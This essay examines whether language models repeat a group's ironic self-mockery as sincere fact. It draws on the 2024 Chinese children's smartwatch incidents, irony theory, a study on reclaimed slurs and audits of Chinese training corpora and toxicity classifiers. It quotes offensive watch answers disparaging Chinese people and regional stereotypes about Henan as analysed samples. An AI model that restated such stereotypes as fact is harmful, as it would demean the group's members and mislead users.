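# When Language Models Repeat a Group's Jokes About Itself as Fact

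## What goes wrong, and the case of a Chinese children's watch

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from very large collections of text, much of it from the web. People on the web often mock their own country, region, profession or community. Much of this mockery is ironic and meant mostly for readers in the same group, who understand how it is intended. A model trained on it may repeat it as plain fact to a member of the group who asks a sincere question. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence on it is mixed. A Chinese case from 2024 illustrates the hypothesis well, although the device involved may not have contained a language model.

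### Two watches in August 2024

In August 2024 a parent in Henan Province posted online a children's smartwatch's answer to the question "Are Chinese people the smartest in the world?" The watch came from Qihoo 360, a Chinese company best known for antivirus software and a search engine. Accounts differ slightly. China Media Project, a US-based group that studies Chinese media, dates the post to 21 August and says the parent's daughter asked the question. VOA's *Smartwatch insults Chinese as authorities struggle to tame AI* (2024) dates it to 22 August, and RADII's *Tech Firm Qihoo 360 Faces Scandal Over Smartwatch’s Racist “AI Hallucination”* has the parent asking.

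In VOA's translation, the answer began "The following is from 360 search". It then described Chinese people as having small eyes, noses, mouths and eyebrows on big faces, with heads that look the largest of any race. According to the answer, there are smart people in China, "but I admit that the stupid ones are ..." On the Four Great Inventions (the compass, gunpowder, papermaking and printing), a standard point of national pride, the answer read "History can be fabricated," and it credited Westerners with inventing everything modern, from mobile phones to highways. RADII's version ends with the question of how Chinese people "have the face to boast" of being the smartest.

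We can only guess at the text's origin, because none of the three outlets names the page it came from. The phrase "I admit" suggests a Chinese author, since people use it to concede something against their own side. The opening also reads like a mock proof, in which small features make the head look big and a big head must hold a big brain. Somebody may well have written it as a sarcastic reply to this question on a forum. But a bitter author who meant every word could have written the same lines, as could a foreigner posing as Chinese.

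Many Chinese readers took the answer as an insult, and some suspected foreign interference. One user of the microblogging site Weibo, quoted by VOA, asked the company, "Don't you audit the third-party data you access?" A blogger feared that "it might be infiltrated from the outside." If a Chinese author did write the text as a joke for other Chinese readers, every sign of that was lost before it reached the watch, and some Chinese readers mistook it for an attack by outsiders. The scandal stayed fairly small. Posts about the watch drew barely four million views, according to China Media Project, and Weibo users remarked that the story had not trended the way perceived insults to China usually do. Qihoo 360's shares fell 3.69% the next day.

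Zhou Hongyi, the company's founder, apologised. He said the watch ran software from May 2022 and answered questions without artificial intelligence, "by crawling information from public websites on the Internet." He added that the company had removed the harmful material and was upgrading the software to an "AI version". According to RADII, the watch also came off the market until the update was ready.

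China Media Project doubted the explanation. Qihoo 360 had been selling the watch on the shopping site JD.com as having an "AI voice support function", and the company had a history of denials about the software on its children's watches. RADII reports that in 2014 the company's public relations team denied security flaws in a watch, then admitted them. RADII describes the 2024 watch as marketed with an AI chatbot, AI drawing and AI cartoons.

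Zhou is probably right about the mechanism, though these are fair grounds for suspicion. "AI voice support" could describe speech recognition, which a watch needs to take a spoken question. The chatbot in the marketing is harder to explain, but the first line of the answer credits 360's search engine. The watch had also been on sale since at least June 2022, months before ChatGPT made conversational models a consumer product. That supports Zhou only a little, because language models already existed by then.

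Zhou confused the account by adding that even the newest AI hallucinates, meaning that it makes things up, and much of the coverage repeated this explanation. If the watch copied a web page, though, it accurately reproduced a real text rather than hallucinating. The mistake was giving that text as the answer to a child's question.

A second brand had the same trouble that month. A parent posted a video about a child who had asked a Little Genius watch whether Chinese people are honest. *小天才手表现死亡威胁* (张, 2026), written for the technology site DoNews, quotes the answer, which called Chinese people "the most dishonest people in the world" and the most hypocritical, and added that even calling them people sullies the word. *告别野蛮生长，儿童手表大变局* (张, 2026) reports that the parent smashed the watch and complained. Little Genius responded that the answer had come from Xiaodu, a third-party app. It took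 the material down and promised a full check.

*China-Made Little Genius AI Smartwatch Delivers an Ironic Response*, from The Day After AI, gives an English version of this answer that begins "In my experience". The phrase would again suggest a human author, since a watch has no experience of dishonest people. But it is weak evidence, because The Day After AI is a small blog that credits the Hong Kong outlet HK01, and the Chinese quotation in DoNews lacks the phrase.

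The OECD incident database entry *Chinese Children’s AI Watches Spout Offensive and False Content* groups 360 and Little Genius with a third maker, Xiaomi, and records that the companies blamed third-party data or unofficial firmware. The entry also states that the devices "generated" the answers, but this wording proves little because an AI system wrote the summary. Little Genius named the app that supplied the answer but did not explain how the app had put it together, so its case is weaker evidence about the mechanism than the 360 case.

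If Zhou's account is right, a Chinese child asked a sincere question and received web mockery of Chinese people as a serious answer, so that part of the worry is real. The case does not show that a trained language model will do the same, or whether the original author was joking.

### How a model comes by its answers

Copying a page and generating a sentence are different processes, even when they produce the same words. Huanqiu's *360周鸿祎:AI的发展是必然趋势,要充分掌握大模型的核心技术* reports that Zhou described the difference to reporters at the launch of another 360 product. Zhou said that search simply copies knowledge, whereas a large model tries to "eat" all of it and loses detail in the process.

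The first stage of training is pretraining. Engineers collect a very large body of text, the corpus, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. SJTU's *Hello, AI*, a textbook from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, puts large language models under just this heading: predicting the next token. Written out, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the following sum, the loss, as small as possible:

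$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives it based on the tokens before it. Suppose a corpus contains one question ten times, followed seven times by an ordinary reply and three times by the same insult. The loss is lowest when the model gives the insult a probability of 0.3, whether or not the three people who wrote it were joking. Real corpora rarely repeat a question so exactly, and a model has to generalise from similar passages, but training still pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. The World Economic Forum explainer *Here's Why You Can't Tell If ChatGPT Is Telling The Truth* makes the general point that statistically likely sentences "are not the same as verifiable truths".

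A model can learn to tell a joking thread from an earnest one when the surrounding text shows the difference. The formula has no term for sincerity, but it rewards anything that improves prediction, and recognizing a joke often helps predict what comes next, such as laughter, a second joke, or a reply from someone who took the post seriously. This doesn't establish how the model will use that distinction when a user later asks a question without a thread around it.

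Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given the child's question, it may write an answer, three more quiz questions, or a forum argument. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They first train it further on example conversations in which the assistant answers well. Then people, or other models, rate alternative answers, and the developers train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. The result is a chat model, which is what most people talk to.

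Post-training could both reduce this problem and make it worse. Raters mark down insults, so a chat model should be much less likely than its base model to call anybody the stupidest in the world. But the example answers also teach the model a steady, informative tone. A base model that repeats a forum joke may also repeat the forum's tone, which can alert a reader that something is off. If a milder version of the joke gets past post-training, it reads like an encyclopaedia entry, and the reader loses that clue.

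Many products add retrieval, which means the system searches the web or a database for passages that seem to match the question. A simple system reads out the best match, which is what Zhou described. Newer ones place the passages in the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. Unlike the old watch, they can paraphrase. A model that condenses a sarcastic post into one neutral sentence may keep the claim but discard the exaggeration and slang that marked it as sarcasm.

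The two routes also need different fixes. A search company can remove text from its answers by deleting the page from its index, as 360 apparently did within a day. Nobody can delete a sentence from a trained model in the same way, because its influence is spread across many parameters that also affect other outputs. Developers have to filter the training data beforehand, retrain the model, or check its output. Zhou has proposed the last of these, using search to verify and correct a model's answers. This should work well for a date or the dose of a medicine, but a search about a nation's character may return the mockery itself.

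### What counts as the failure, and what does not

An assertion is a statement that its speaker presents as true. Irony here means saying something without asserting it, usually to show an attitude towards people who would assert it. In-group mockery is disparaging talk about a group by its own members, often ironic and meant for other members. A member question is a question about a group from a user who belongs to it and says so or shows it through language or wording. The failure occurs when a language model answers a member question by repeating in-group mockery as an assertion.

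The Chinese child's question barely fits, because the child did not say "we" or "as a Chinese person". Asking a Chinese watch in Chinese showed that the child belonged to the group.

Prejudice against outsiders can produce the same sentence as a group's joke about itself. Both involve stereotypes, generalisations that ascribe a trait to the members of a group. If a foreign racist wrote the text about small eyes and big heads and meant it, the watch passed on hate speech, and a filter that removes hostile text targets the right material. But an author mocking their own group may use the same words affectionately, or to ridicule people who believe them. Removing that text deletes part of a community's own conversation, while keeping it without its context leaves only the insult.

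A model also doesn't fail when it writes a joke the user asked for. If a lawyer requests five jokes about greedy lawyers for a retirement party, the model can write them without claiming that lawyers are greedy. It would be a failure if the same lawyer seriously asked whether the profession attracts greedy people and the model repeated the premise of one of those jokes as fact.

Fair criticism is the hardest to separate from joking. Groups have real faults, their members often know them best, and much in-group mockery contains a complaint that its author would defend. An assistant should therefore judge a claim by whether it has support outside the joke. A programmer who asks whether programmers underestimate how long projects take should get an honest answer, with the evidence and its limits, even if it is unflattering. An assistant should not answer every member's question with praise,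 and telling the child that Chinese people are the smartest in the world would also have been a bad answer.

Chinese controversies over AI products often lump these cases together. According to VOA, Chinese social media users found in October 2023 that an iFLYTEK learning device had produced an essay calling Mao Zedong "a man who had no magnanimity", and the company's share price fell 10%. That essay judged a historical figure, a judgment historians can debate using documents. The OECD entry lists denial of the Nanjing Massacre among the offending answers, which is a falsehood about an event. Neither is a group's joke about itself, although a censor or an angry parent may see all of them as the same problem.

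### The links in the chain

The hypothesis requires five steps to happen in sequence, and no known study follows a single joke through all of them. Evidence usually bears on one step, so a result that looks strong can leave the others untested.

1. The joke. Members of a group write disparaging things about it without asserting them, or without asserting all of them. For the 360 watch this is plausible from the wording and unproven.
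2. The corpus. The joke gets into the training text in some quantity, and the signs that it was a joke get lost or thinned out. Zhou's account puts the text on a public website, where a crawler gathering training data could also have found it. Nobody has shown that one did.
3. Training. The model takes up the content of the joke as something to say about the group, and post-training does not remove it. On Zhou's account the watch skipped this link altogether. Eric Liu, an analyst at China Digital Times, described a political parallel to VOA: a model trained on leftist Chinese websites that support Mao would rebuke the reformer Deng Xiaoping, against the party's own line. Liu was predicting what such a model would do, and had not tested one.
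4. The cue. Something in the question marks the user as a member, and the mark makes the mockery more likely, perhaps because the user's wording resembles the threads where members mock themselves. A search engine of the kind Zhou described would presumably have given the same text to anyone who put the question in Chinese, so the watch is no evidence for this link. The effect could also run the other way. Audits, which send a model many controlled prompts and compare the answers, often find models kinder to the user's own group.
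5. The answer. The mockery comes out as an assertion, with no hint that anyone ever meant it otherwise. Here the watch is good evidence. The credit to 360 search told the child which company had found the text, and nothing about who had written it or in what spirit.

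## Why a group's jokes about itself are not claims

Suppose someone films a crowd of Chinese tourists fighting over the last prawns at a hotel buffet, and a Chinese viewer comments "We are hopeless." The comment has the grammar of a claim about a group, but whether it is one depends on what the commenter is using it to do. Two newer accounts of irony explain the comment better than the traditional view, which goes back to Roman rhetoric and holds that an ironic speaker means the opposite of what they say. On the traditional view, the commenter means that the Chinese are full of promise, which can't be right.

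### Echo and pretence

In 1981, the French anthropologist Dan Sperber and the British linguist Deirdre Wilson argued against the traditional view that ironic speakers mean the opposite of what they say. Their paper also appeared in Polish as *Ironia a rozróżnienie między użyciem i przywołaniem* (1986). Their examples are remarks that two people might make in a downpour. "What lovely weather" fits the traditional view because it has a clear opposite. "It seems to be raining" can also be ironic, even though the speaker believes it. "Did you remember to water the flowers?" is a question, and it is hard to say what its opposite would be. Sperber and Wilson also asked why anyone would use irony if it only expressed a plain statement indirectly.

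Their own answer starts from the distinction in logic between using an expression and mentioning it. Someone who uses an expression is talking about whatever it stands for, while someone who mentions it is talking about the expression itself. "These examples are marginal" uses the word "marginal", while "Who dared to call my examples marginal?" mentions it. People can mention whole sentences too, so someone who says "Don't just say 'It's a scandal', do something" has not declared anything a scandal.

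Quotation marks make a mention obvious, but ordinary language often does without them. Sperber and Wilson illustrate this with four versions of a passage from Anthony Trollope's *Barchester Towers*. In the barest version, a character's exasperated question about what to do with "such a woman" appears in the narration without quotation marks or "he asked himself". Readers still know that the character, not Trollope, is asking the question.

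On this account, irony is also an unmarked mention. The speaker echoes a thought that somebody has had, or might have had, and shows that they find it ridiculous, wrong or irrelevant. "What lovely weather" may echo a forecast, or just the hope people had when they set out on a walk. A commenter who writes "We are hopeless" may be presenting someone else's verdict for others to look at, such as that of foreigners sneering under the same video, an official campaign for better manners abroad, or the commenter's aunt.

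Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, add that irony that sounds like criticism must echo an opinion that speaker and hearer can both attribute to somebody. Irony that sounds like praise needs no such definite source, because speakers can always echo general hopes and norms, such as the wish for fine weather or punctual friends. This is why irony so often blames by seeming to praise. In their example, John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament and Mary remarks, "John was certainly knocked out early." The remark works only if somebody had such a result in mind, for instance if Peter had predicted an early defeat or Bill had hoped for one. "We are hopeless" also sounds like criticism, so a reader who has never come across the people who say it in earnest will not recognize the echo and will probably take it literally.

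In *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig objected to the echoic account and proposed that an ironist pretends to be an injudicious person speaking to an uninitiated audience, and wants the real addressees to see through the pretence. On this account, our commenter plays someone foolish enough to condemn more than a billion people over a plate of prawns, speaking to an imaginary listener who agrees. Chinese readers can laugh at both the character and the listener. The 360 watch's answer, which reasoned from small eyes to a big brain, also fits this account well if it was a mock proof, because whoever wrote it would have been playing a character who reasons badly.

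Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that some scholars have found the two accounts indistinguishable and that others have combined them. In the hybrid that Popa-Wyatt (2014) defends, the ironist pretends to hold one thought, perhaps an exaggerated one, to echo another that somebody holds or might hold. This fits our sentence well. The speaker pretends to think that a whole nation is beyond help, which few people believe, to echo the widely held belief that Chinese tourists behave badly.

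On all of these accounts, the ironic commenter asserts nothing about the Chinese, so we don't need to choose between them here. They differ over what a reader has to work out. For Sperber and Wilson, it is whose opinion the words express, and for Clark and Gerrig, it is what kind of foolish speaker the commenter is pretending to be and whom that speaker is addressing. Clark and Gerrig also account for readers who miss the irony, since the pretense includes an imaginary listener who takes the words literally. A chatbot that tells a child the nation is hopeless takes them the same way.

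### Why it matters who is speaking

If a foreigner writes "They are hopeless" under the video, readers have no reason to think the opinion is someone else's. A Chinese author who writes "We are hopeless" condemns themselves too, which people seldom do seriously. Readers also know that outsiders say such things, so the author may be repeating them ironically. Belonging to the group therefore makes irony more likely but doesn't prove it.

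Slurs give the most direct evidence, because researchers have asked group members about them. A reclaimed slur is a word of abuse that its targets have taken up for themselves. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of reclamation in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. In pride reclamation, the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" has. In insular reclamation, which self-mockery resembles, members use the word among themselves as a sign of camaraderie while it stays unacceptable elsewhere.

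The study covers three English slurs, against queer people, Black people and women, which the researchers call the f-word, the n-word and the b-word. They gathered about 12,000 posts from X, added examples from existing hate speech datasets, and chose 100 texts for each slur. Twenty-one annotators finished the task, six to nine per slur, all from communities that have reclaimed these words. The researchers recruited them through networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so they are not a representative sample, and the researchers don't claim that they are.

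Annotators judged each text twice, with only the imagined author changed. They first supposed that the author belonged to the group, and then that the author did not. Each time, they said whether they would want a moderation system to report the text as hate speech.

Annotators' answers changed with the writer's group membership. When the researchers trained a program to predict the answers, it used the writer's membership more often than any other feature. Whether the annotator found the text derogatory and whether the slur targeted the writer also ranked high. Chance and colleagues warn that membership ranked first partly because of the study's design, since the two copies of each text differed only in the writer's membership.

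The paper's comparison with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The classifier gave each text one score, based on the text alone. For the n-word, the share of annotators who would report a text differed from that score by an average of 0.42 when they imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined someone else. The score was the same both times, so the share must have shifted by at least 0.28 on average. Six people annotated the n-word texts, so this is a net change of nearly two votes in six. The same calculation gives minimums close to zero for the other two slurs, but the actual shifts could be much larger, because a share can move from one side of the score to the other and end up equally far from it.

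The factors that seemed to drive the decision also differed by slur. In the predictive program, membership counted for more with the b-word and the f-word, and perceived derogation counted for more with the n-word. This seems inconsistent with the large shift for the n-word, and there are too few texts to settle the matter. The researchers separately analyzed what made annotators change their answer between the two authors. The results were not statistically significant, but they suggest that annotators judged text they found derogatory in much the same way whether or not its author belonged to the group.

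Members also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, the study's measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want about 0.8, but no question for any slur got above 0.33. On what kind of reclamation a text contained, if any, alpha was 0.18 for the b-word, 0.07 for the f-word and 0.05 for the n-word. Some of the disagreement came from missing background. One reader connected a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" with Beyoncé's 2016 album *Lemonade*, while another thought the post was nonsense. An interviewee described lines "written deadpan with no context" that "could be nothing or hate speech." Divisions within a group also mattered. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they thought of it as belonging to cisgender gay men.

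An earlier study, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024), used the same pair of imagined authors. Six gender-queer annotators judged 109 templates taken from posts by non-binary Twitter users. But the study's definition of harm counts most offences, including negative stereotyping, only when an outsider commits them. Annotators who followed the definition had to judge members more leniently, so their judgments aren't independent evidence of how much membership matters.

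All this evidence is indirect, because a slur is a single word, not a whole joke, and wanting a post reported is different from taking it as an assertion. The evidence bears on the first step, the joke itself, and supports the modest conclusion that members judge identical words differently depending on who they think wrote them. Members also differ from one another in these judgments.

### Self-mockery on the Chinese internet

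Chinese has a word for this kind of talk, *zichao*, or self-mockery. The conference paper *The classed practice of self-mockery* takes as its main example *diaosi*, a crude term that literally means "dick string" and roughly means "loser". According to South China Morning Post's *China's underdog youth find success in 'diaosi'* (2013), people first used the word as an insult, but by 2013 many young Chinese proudly applied it to themselves, and an online game of that name had a billboard in Times Square. Yang, Tang and Wang (2015), in *Diaosi as infrapolitics*, connect the word with "cultural intimacy", a term coined by the anthropologist Michael Herzfeld for the traits that embarrass a group in front of outsiders but give its members a sense of belonging.

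People in very different positions called themselves *diaosi*. Well-paid programmers did, and also called themselves "code peasants" who "moved bricks" for a living. This was partly a boast, since everyone knew what programmers earned. *The Makings of Subaltern Subjects* (Sum, 2016) finds the same label among second-generation migrant workers with little hope, at a time when policy-makers spoke of a strong China and of raising the "quality" of its population. "I'm just a diaosi" is therefore a pose when a programmer says it, but may be a fair description when a migrant worker does.

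Later labels were gloomier. *Sang* means mourning, and *tangping*, "lying flat", means giving up on the competition for jobs and housing. *The Involution of Freedom in Yabi Subculture*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, describes all three as a digital release valve for a disaffected generation. If that is right, the jokes express a real complaint, and treating them as pure play would miss it.

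People from a province and outsiders both tell jokes about it. Chinese internet users call sneering at other people's home regions *diyu hei* ("regional blackening"), and Henan, the home province of the parent who posted the 360 watch's answer, is a frequent target. A stock joke is that people from Henan steal manhole covers, and some people from Henan tell it about themselves.

Bitter talk about the nation has a more literary history. Lu Xun's *The True Story of Ah Q*, from the early 1920s, follows a man who talks himself into seeing every humiliation as a victory. Lu Xun meant it as criticism of his countrymen, and Chinese writers still call each other Ah Q. Others criticize the country by pretending to praise it. "Amazing, my country", the title of a 2018 documentary celebrating China's achievements, became a sarcastic comment that people leave under bad news. Readers easily recognize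 the sarcasm because they know the official pride it echoes, but a flat "Chinese people are like this" gives them fewer signs of how it is meant.

### Four people who write "We are hopeless"

Go back to the prawns, and imagine the same comment from four different people.

Someone joking about their own group may be thinking of an uncle, or somebody very like him, and mean the joke affectionately. Sperber and Wilson analyse a similar case, in which a woman learns that her husband has fiddled his travel expenses to buy her a present and tells him, "You're so naughty." She echoes a criticism that other people could fairly make, but dismisses it, and the childish word "naughty" shows her tenderness. Insults can also be friendly inside a group. Dorn and colleagues cite research on trans and non-binary communities in which mock rudeness builds solidarity.

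Another commenter has just read twenty foreign comments about Chinese manners and writes "We are hopeless," ironically echoing the foreigners' contempt to mock them. This commenter may not mean it affectionately or find the video funny.

A third commenter has seen too many such videos and writes the comment in sincere despair. This commenter is making an assertion, but what people do at a buffet is still poor evidence about a nation.

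The last is hostile. The writer may be an outsider using "we" as a disguise, or a Chinese person who despises other Chinese people. Some Chinese people do call their compatriots *zhina*, an old Japanese name for China that Chinese readers take as a slur, and mean it as an insult.

The same three words appear in print in all four cases. When a model repeats them as fact, it passes on a real claim if the writer was despairing or hostile, but makes one up if the writer was joking or echoing someone else.

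Real authors don't keep to one of these roles. Sperber and Wilson expect this because they treat irony as an attitude, and attitudes vary in degree and can mix. Mark Antony repeats "Brutus is an honourable man" with a little more irony each time, and no single repetition turns it from praise into mockery. When Alice tells Humpty Dumpty that he seems very clever at explaining words, Sperber and Wilson hear awe, bafflement and a touch of irony all at once. A speaker can even be ironic while agreeing with every word, like a mother who looks at a filthy bedroom and says "I love children who keep their rooms clean."

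People have particular reasons to half mean jokes about themselves. A programmer about to miss a deadline may joke that programmers can't estimate anything, which lets them complain and take it back if a colleague objects. Repetition makes it even harder to tell what a speaker means. Sperber and Wilson point out that "fat chance" began as irony, but hearers now understand it as "little chance" without noticing the irony. Someone who calls themselves a *diaosi* for the hundredth time may no longer be mocking anyone, or even complaining.

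For this reason, asking members to sort such posts into jokes and claims would not settle which are which. Fuller context would have resolved some of the annotators' disagreements in the slur study, but not how to classify a post whose own author couldn't say how much of it they meant.

### One post, stripped

In an invented example, somebody on a forum for people from Henan who work in Shanghai posts a photo of an advertisement for a flat that reads "No Henan tenants". A user whose profile gives a Henan home town replies, "The landlord is right, we Henan people can't be trusted. I've already sold the manhole cover outside his door, and tonight I'm coming back for the lamp post." The reply ends with the smirking dog emoji that Chinese users add to mark a joke. Nobody on the forum could miss the joke, because the user is echoing the landlord, playing a cheerful thief, and addressing people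 who have heard the manhole joke all their lives.

When a joke is copied without its author's profile, the word "we" doesn't show that the author is from Henan, because anyone can type "we", including someone who hates Henan. The 2026 slur study removed the handles from its texts and showed annotators no profiles, so it had to tell them whom to imagine as the author.

*From Political Depression to Creative Praxis*, another essay in the *Made in China Journal*, observes that an inside joke relies on shared references and "binds those already in the know". If the forum's name is removed, a reader from elsewhere sees a confession to an oddly specific theft and has no way of knowing that the people it addressed were all from Henan.

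The thread is lost next. Without the advertisement, "the landlord" could be anyone, and the text no longer shows whose contempt it is. By Sperber and Wilson's test this is the worst loss, because when irony sounds like criticism, readers need someone to attribute the criticism to. Only readers who know Henan's reputation can still supply a source from memory.

Only the tone is left, and it now depends on a lamp post and a dog. Suppose a cleaning program deletes the emoji, and a summary then keeps only what looks like the main point, "Henan people can't be trusted," which also loses the "we." In their original paper, Sperber and Wilson imagine someone saying "What lovely weather" in an ordinary voice on a long-distance call. The listener can't see the rain and will take the remark as sincere. To hear the irony, the listener would have to know already what the speaker thinks of the weather,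 and a reader of the summary doesn't even know that there was a speaker.

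## What Chinese-language training text contains

A joke like the one about the manhole cover can affect a model only if it is in the model's training text. Companies keep this text private for most commercial models, so outsiders have to check open corpora instead, which anyone may download and some developers have used. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, trained its InternLM models on a corpus called WanJuan. Many of these corpora draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies billions of web pages a month.

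Researchers have measured how much spam and pornography the open corpora contain, and how much of one large collection a classifier labels as toxic. These measurements don't include a count of a group's jokes about itself.

### Spam, pornography and gambling

*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 open Chinese corpora and six Common Crawl snapshots, one from each February from 2021 to 2026. Its method relies on how a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, learns its vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from small pieces of text and repeatedly joins the pair that most often occurs side by side, so a phrase that recurs often enough becomes a single token. That is why many of the longest Chinese tokens people found in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024 were phrases from spam, pornography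 and gambling sites.

The researchers trained a new tokenizer on a small sample of each corpus and counted how often each token occurred. They then searched the web for each token and gave the results to a language model they had trained to sort tokens into six categories: normal content, adult content, online gambling, online gaming, online video, and "anomalous", meaning odd or incomplete phrases. The model was right on 97% of tokens that experts had already sorted. When the researchers sampled 0.25% of a test corpus, the category estimates had a relative error of about 4%, and the job ran 148 times faster.

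Zhang and colleagues count everything except normal content as pollution. By that measure, 83% of the Chinese part of OSCAR, a multilingual corpus, was pollution, most of it adult content. Google's mC4 was 25% pollution, nearly all of it gambling content. Five corpora with stricter filtering or more selective sources, including WanJuan, had less than 1%. Pollution in the Common Crawl snapshots ranged from 35% to 80% and was highest in 2026.

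The researchers computed these percentages only over tokens of three or more Chinese characters, and most everyday Chinese words have one or two. A pornographic site that repeats the same menu on a thousand pages produces many long tokens, while an essay splits mostly into short ones, which the calculation excludes. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 68.72% adult content in the 2026 snapshot is therefore a share of these long tokens. The share of all the text is probably much lower.

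The method also can't find mockery of a group. Each word in "Chinese people are hopeless" is ordinary and would count as normal content. Zhang and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem, a gambling brand whose name joins the Chinese words for "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD", each harmless by itself. BPE can still catch the brand because spammers repeat it exactly, but people who mock their own country vary the wording. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity usually depends on context within the sentence, so auditing for it requires methods that work on whole sentences or documents.

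The audit shows how much cleaning matters. The most polluted corpus had over 160 times the pollution of the least polluted. In a more direct comparison, the full version of ChineseWebText had 2.35% pollution and its cleaner version had 0.50%. If the amount of forum jokes varies nearly as much between corpora, researchers can infer little from a finding about one corpus about a model trained on another.

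### Scores for quality and toxicity

*ChineseWebText 2.0* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a successor to that corpus, merges several existing corpora into a collection of 1.8 billion texts. It gives each text as a whole a quality score and a toxicity score, so developers can choose which texts to train on.

Before scoring the texts, they used rules to delete many of them. They dropped texts shorter than 200 characters, because they judged that short texts convey little knowledge, and documents whose lines averaged fewer than ten characters. They also removed near-duplicates and texts in which sensitive words filled more than half of any line.

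The length rules probably remove many forum jokes. In Chinese, the reply about the manhole cover would be about forty characters long, so it would be kept only as part of a longer page, such as the whole thread. The other replies would then be kept too and help show that it was a joke. But a thread of quick one-liners is also likely to fail the rule on line length. A two-thousand-character essay lamenting the national character easily passes both rules. If that is typical, this kind of cleaning keeps earnest criticism of a group more often than jokes about it, which is some evidence against the hypothesis.

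The quality score comes from a classifier that the researchers trained to tell Wikipedia entries, books, poems, news and question-and-answer pairs from pages taken straight from Common Crawl. Because many crawled pages are good, they then had the classifier relabel samples of the crawl and trained it again. A high score therefore means roughly that a text resembles the curated examples. About 18% of the data scored between 0.2 and 0.3, about 18% between 0.3 and 0.4, and another large group above 0.9. Human checkers accepted more than 90% of the texts that scored above 0.5 and 80% of those in the lowest band. They judged whether a text was informative, fluent, coherent and free of toxic content, but not whether its author was serious, so deadpan satire could pass.

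To detect toxicity, the researchers used fastText, a fast, simple classifier that judges a text mainly by its words and short phrases. They first trained it on four sets of labelled comments (COLD, ToxiCN, SWSR and CDial-Bias), adding 80,000 texts from their own collection as harmless examples. They then ran the classifier on part of the collection and had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, check every text that scored above 0.5. They retrained the classifier using the model's labels and repeated the procedure once.

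In the finished collection, 97.41% of the texts have a toxicity score of 0.0. The researchers treat a text as toxic only if it scores above 0.99, and 1,632,620 texts do, or about one in 1,100. Their definition of toxicity includes pornography, so the share of texts that insult a group should be smaller.

But the classifier probably missed many toxic texts. Judging by the formulas in the paper, the researchers checked 300 texts it had flagged and 300 it had passed. They agreed with 251 of the flags and found 7 toxic texts among those it had passed. If the 300 passed texts were typical, the collection holds about 42 million toxic texts that the classifier didn't flag, roughly 25 times as many as it flagged. Seven cases are too few for a firm estimate, but even a rate of one in 300 would mean that the classifier missed more toxic texts than it found.

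A developer who deletes everything above the threshold would probably remove self-mocking jokes full of swearwords but could keep "Henan people can't be trusted", which contains no rude word and might well score zero. Such politely worded jokes are also the easiest to mistake for plain claims.

### Comments from Zhihu, Weibo and Tieba

The toxicity classifier's four training sets come from places where Chinese people argue and joke. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site, and Tieba is a large collection of topic forums run by the search company Baidu. The counts below are from *ChineseWebText 2.0*.

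| Set | Source | Texts | Labelled offensive, toxic, sexist or biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | Zhihu, Weibo | 37,480 | 48.1% |
| CDial-Bias | Zhihu | 28,343 | 25.5% |
| ToxiCN | Zhihu, Tieba | 12,011 | 53.8% |
| SWSR | Weibo | 8,969 | 34.5% |

The share of abuse in these datasets doesn't measure how common abuse is on Zhihu, because the researchers selected material likely to contain it. In *COLD*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) first looked at posts from Zhihu and Weibo, found offensive ones "sparse", and attributed this to the platforms' moderation. They then searched for terms likely to turn up abuse, including slurs, the names of provinces, "Chinese people" and *diyu hei* itself, and also collected comments from Zhihu discussions of race, gender and region. For *SWSR*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2021) searched Weibo for posts containing any of seven terms, such as "feminism", "sexual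 harassment" and "bitch", and collected the comments on them. ToxiCN and CDial-Bias also focus on discussion of particular groups.

Searching by topic is useful for training a classifier, because a random sample would contain too few offensive comments to learn from. But the resulting shares can't be used as rates for the web. The share of offensive comments in COLD is more than 500 times the share of flagged texts in ChineseWebText 2.0. Different definitions explain part of that gap, but the COLD team also searched for abuse, while the ChineseWebText 2.0 team started from corpora that several teams had already cleaned. *CORGI-PM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) drew on existing corpora instead of social media, but its 32,900 sentences have the same limitation, because a program first picked out the ones likely to show gender bias.

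The datasets are also getting old. *Chinese Offensive Language Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that COLD may no longer reflect how people insult each other online. Researchers still rely on it. For example, *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) uses it as the core data for a new classifier. Self-mocking language also dates quickly, as the shift from *diaosi* to "lying flat" showed.

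### What the labels leave out

COLD has no label for who is speaking. Annotators decided whether a comment was offensive. In the test portion, they also marked whether an offensive comment attacked an individual or a group, and whether an inoffensive one opposed prejudice. In one example from their instructions, someone who says they come from Henan defends Henan people against the charge of bad manners. The label, "anti-bias", doesn't record that the writer identifies as a member of the group.

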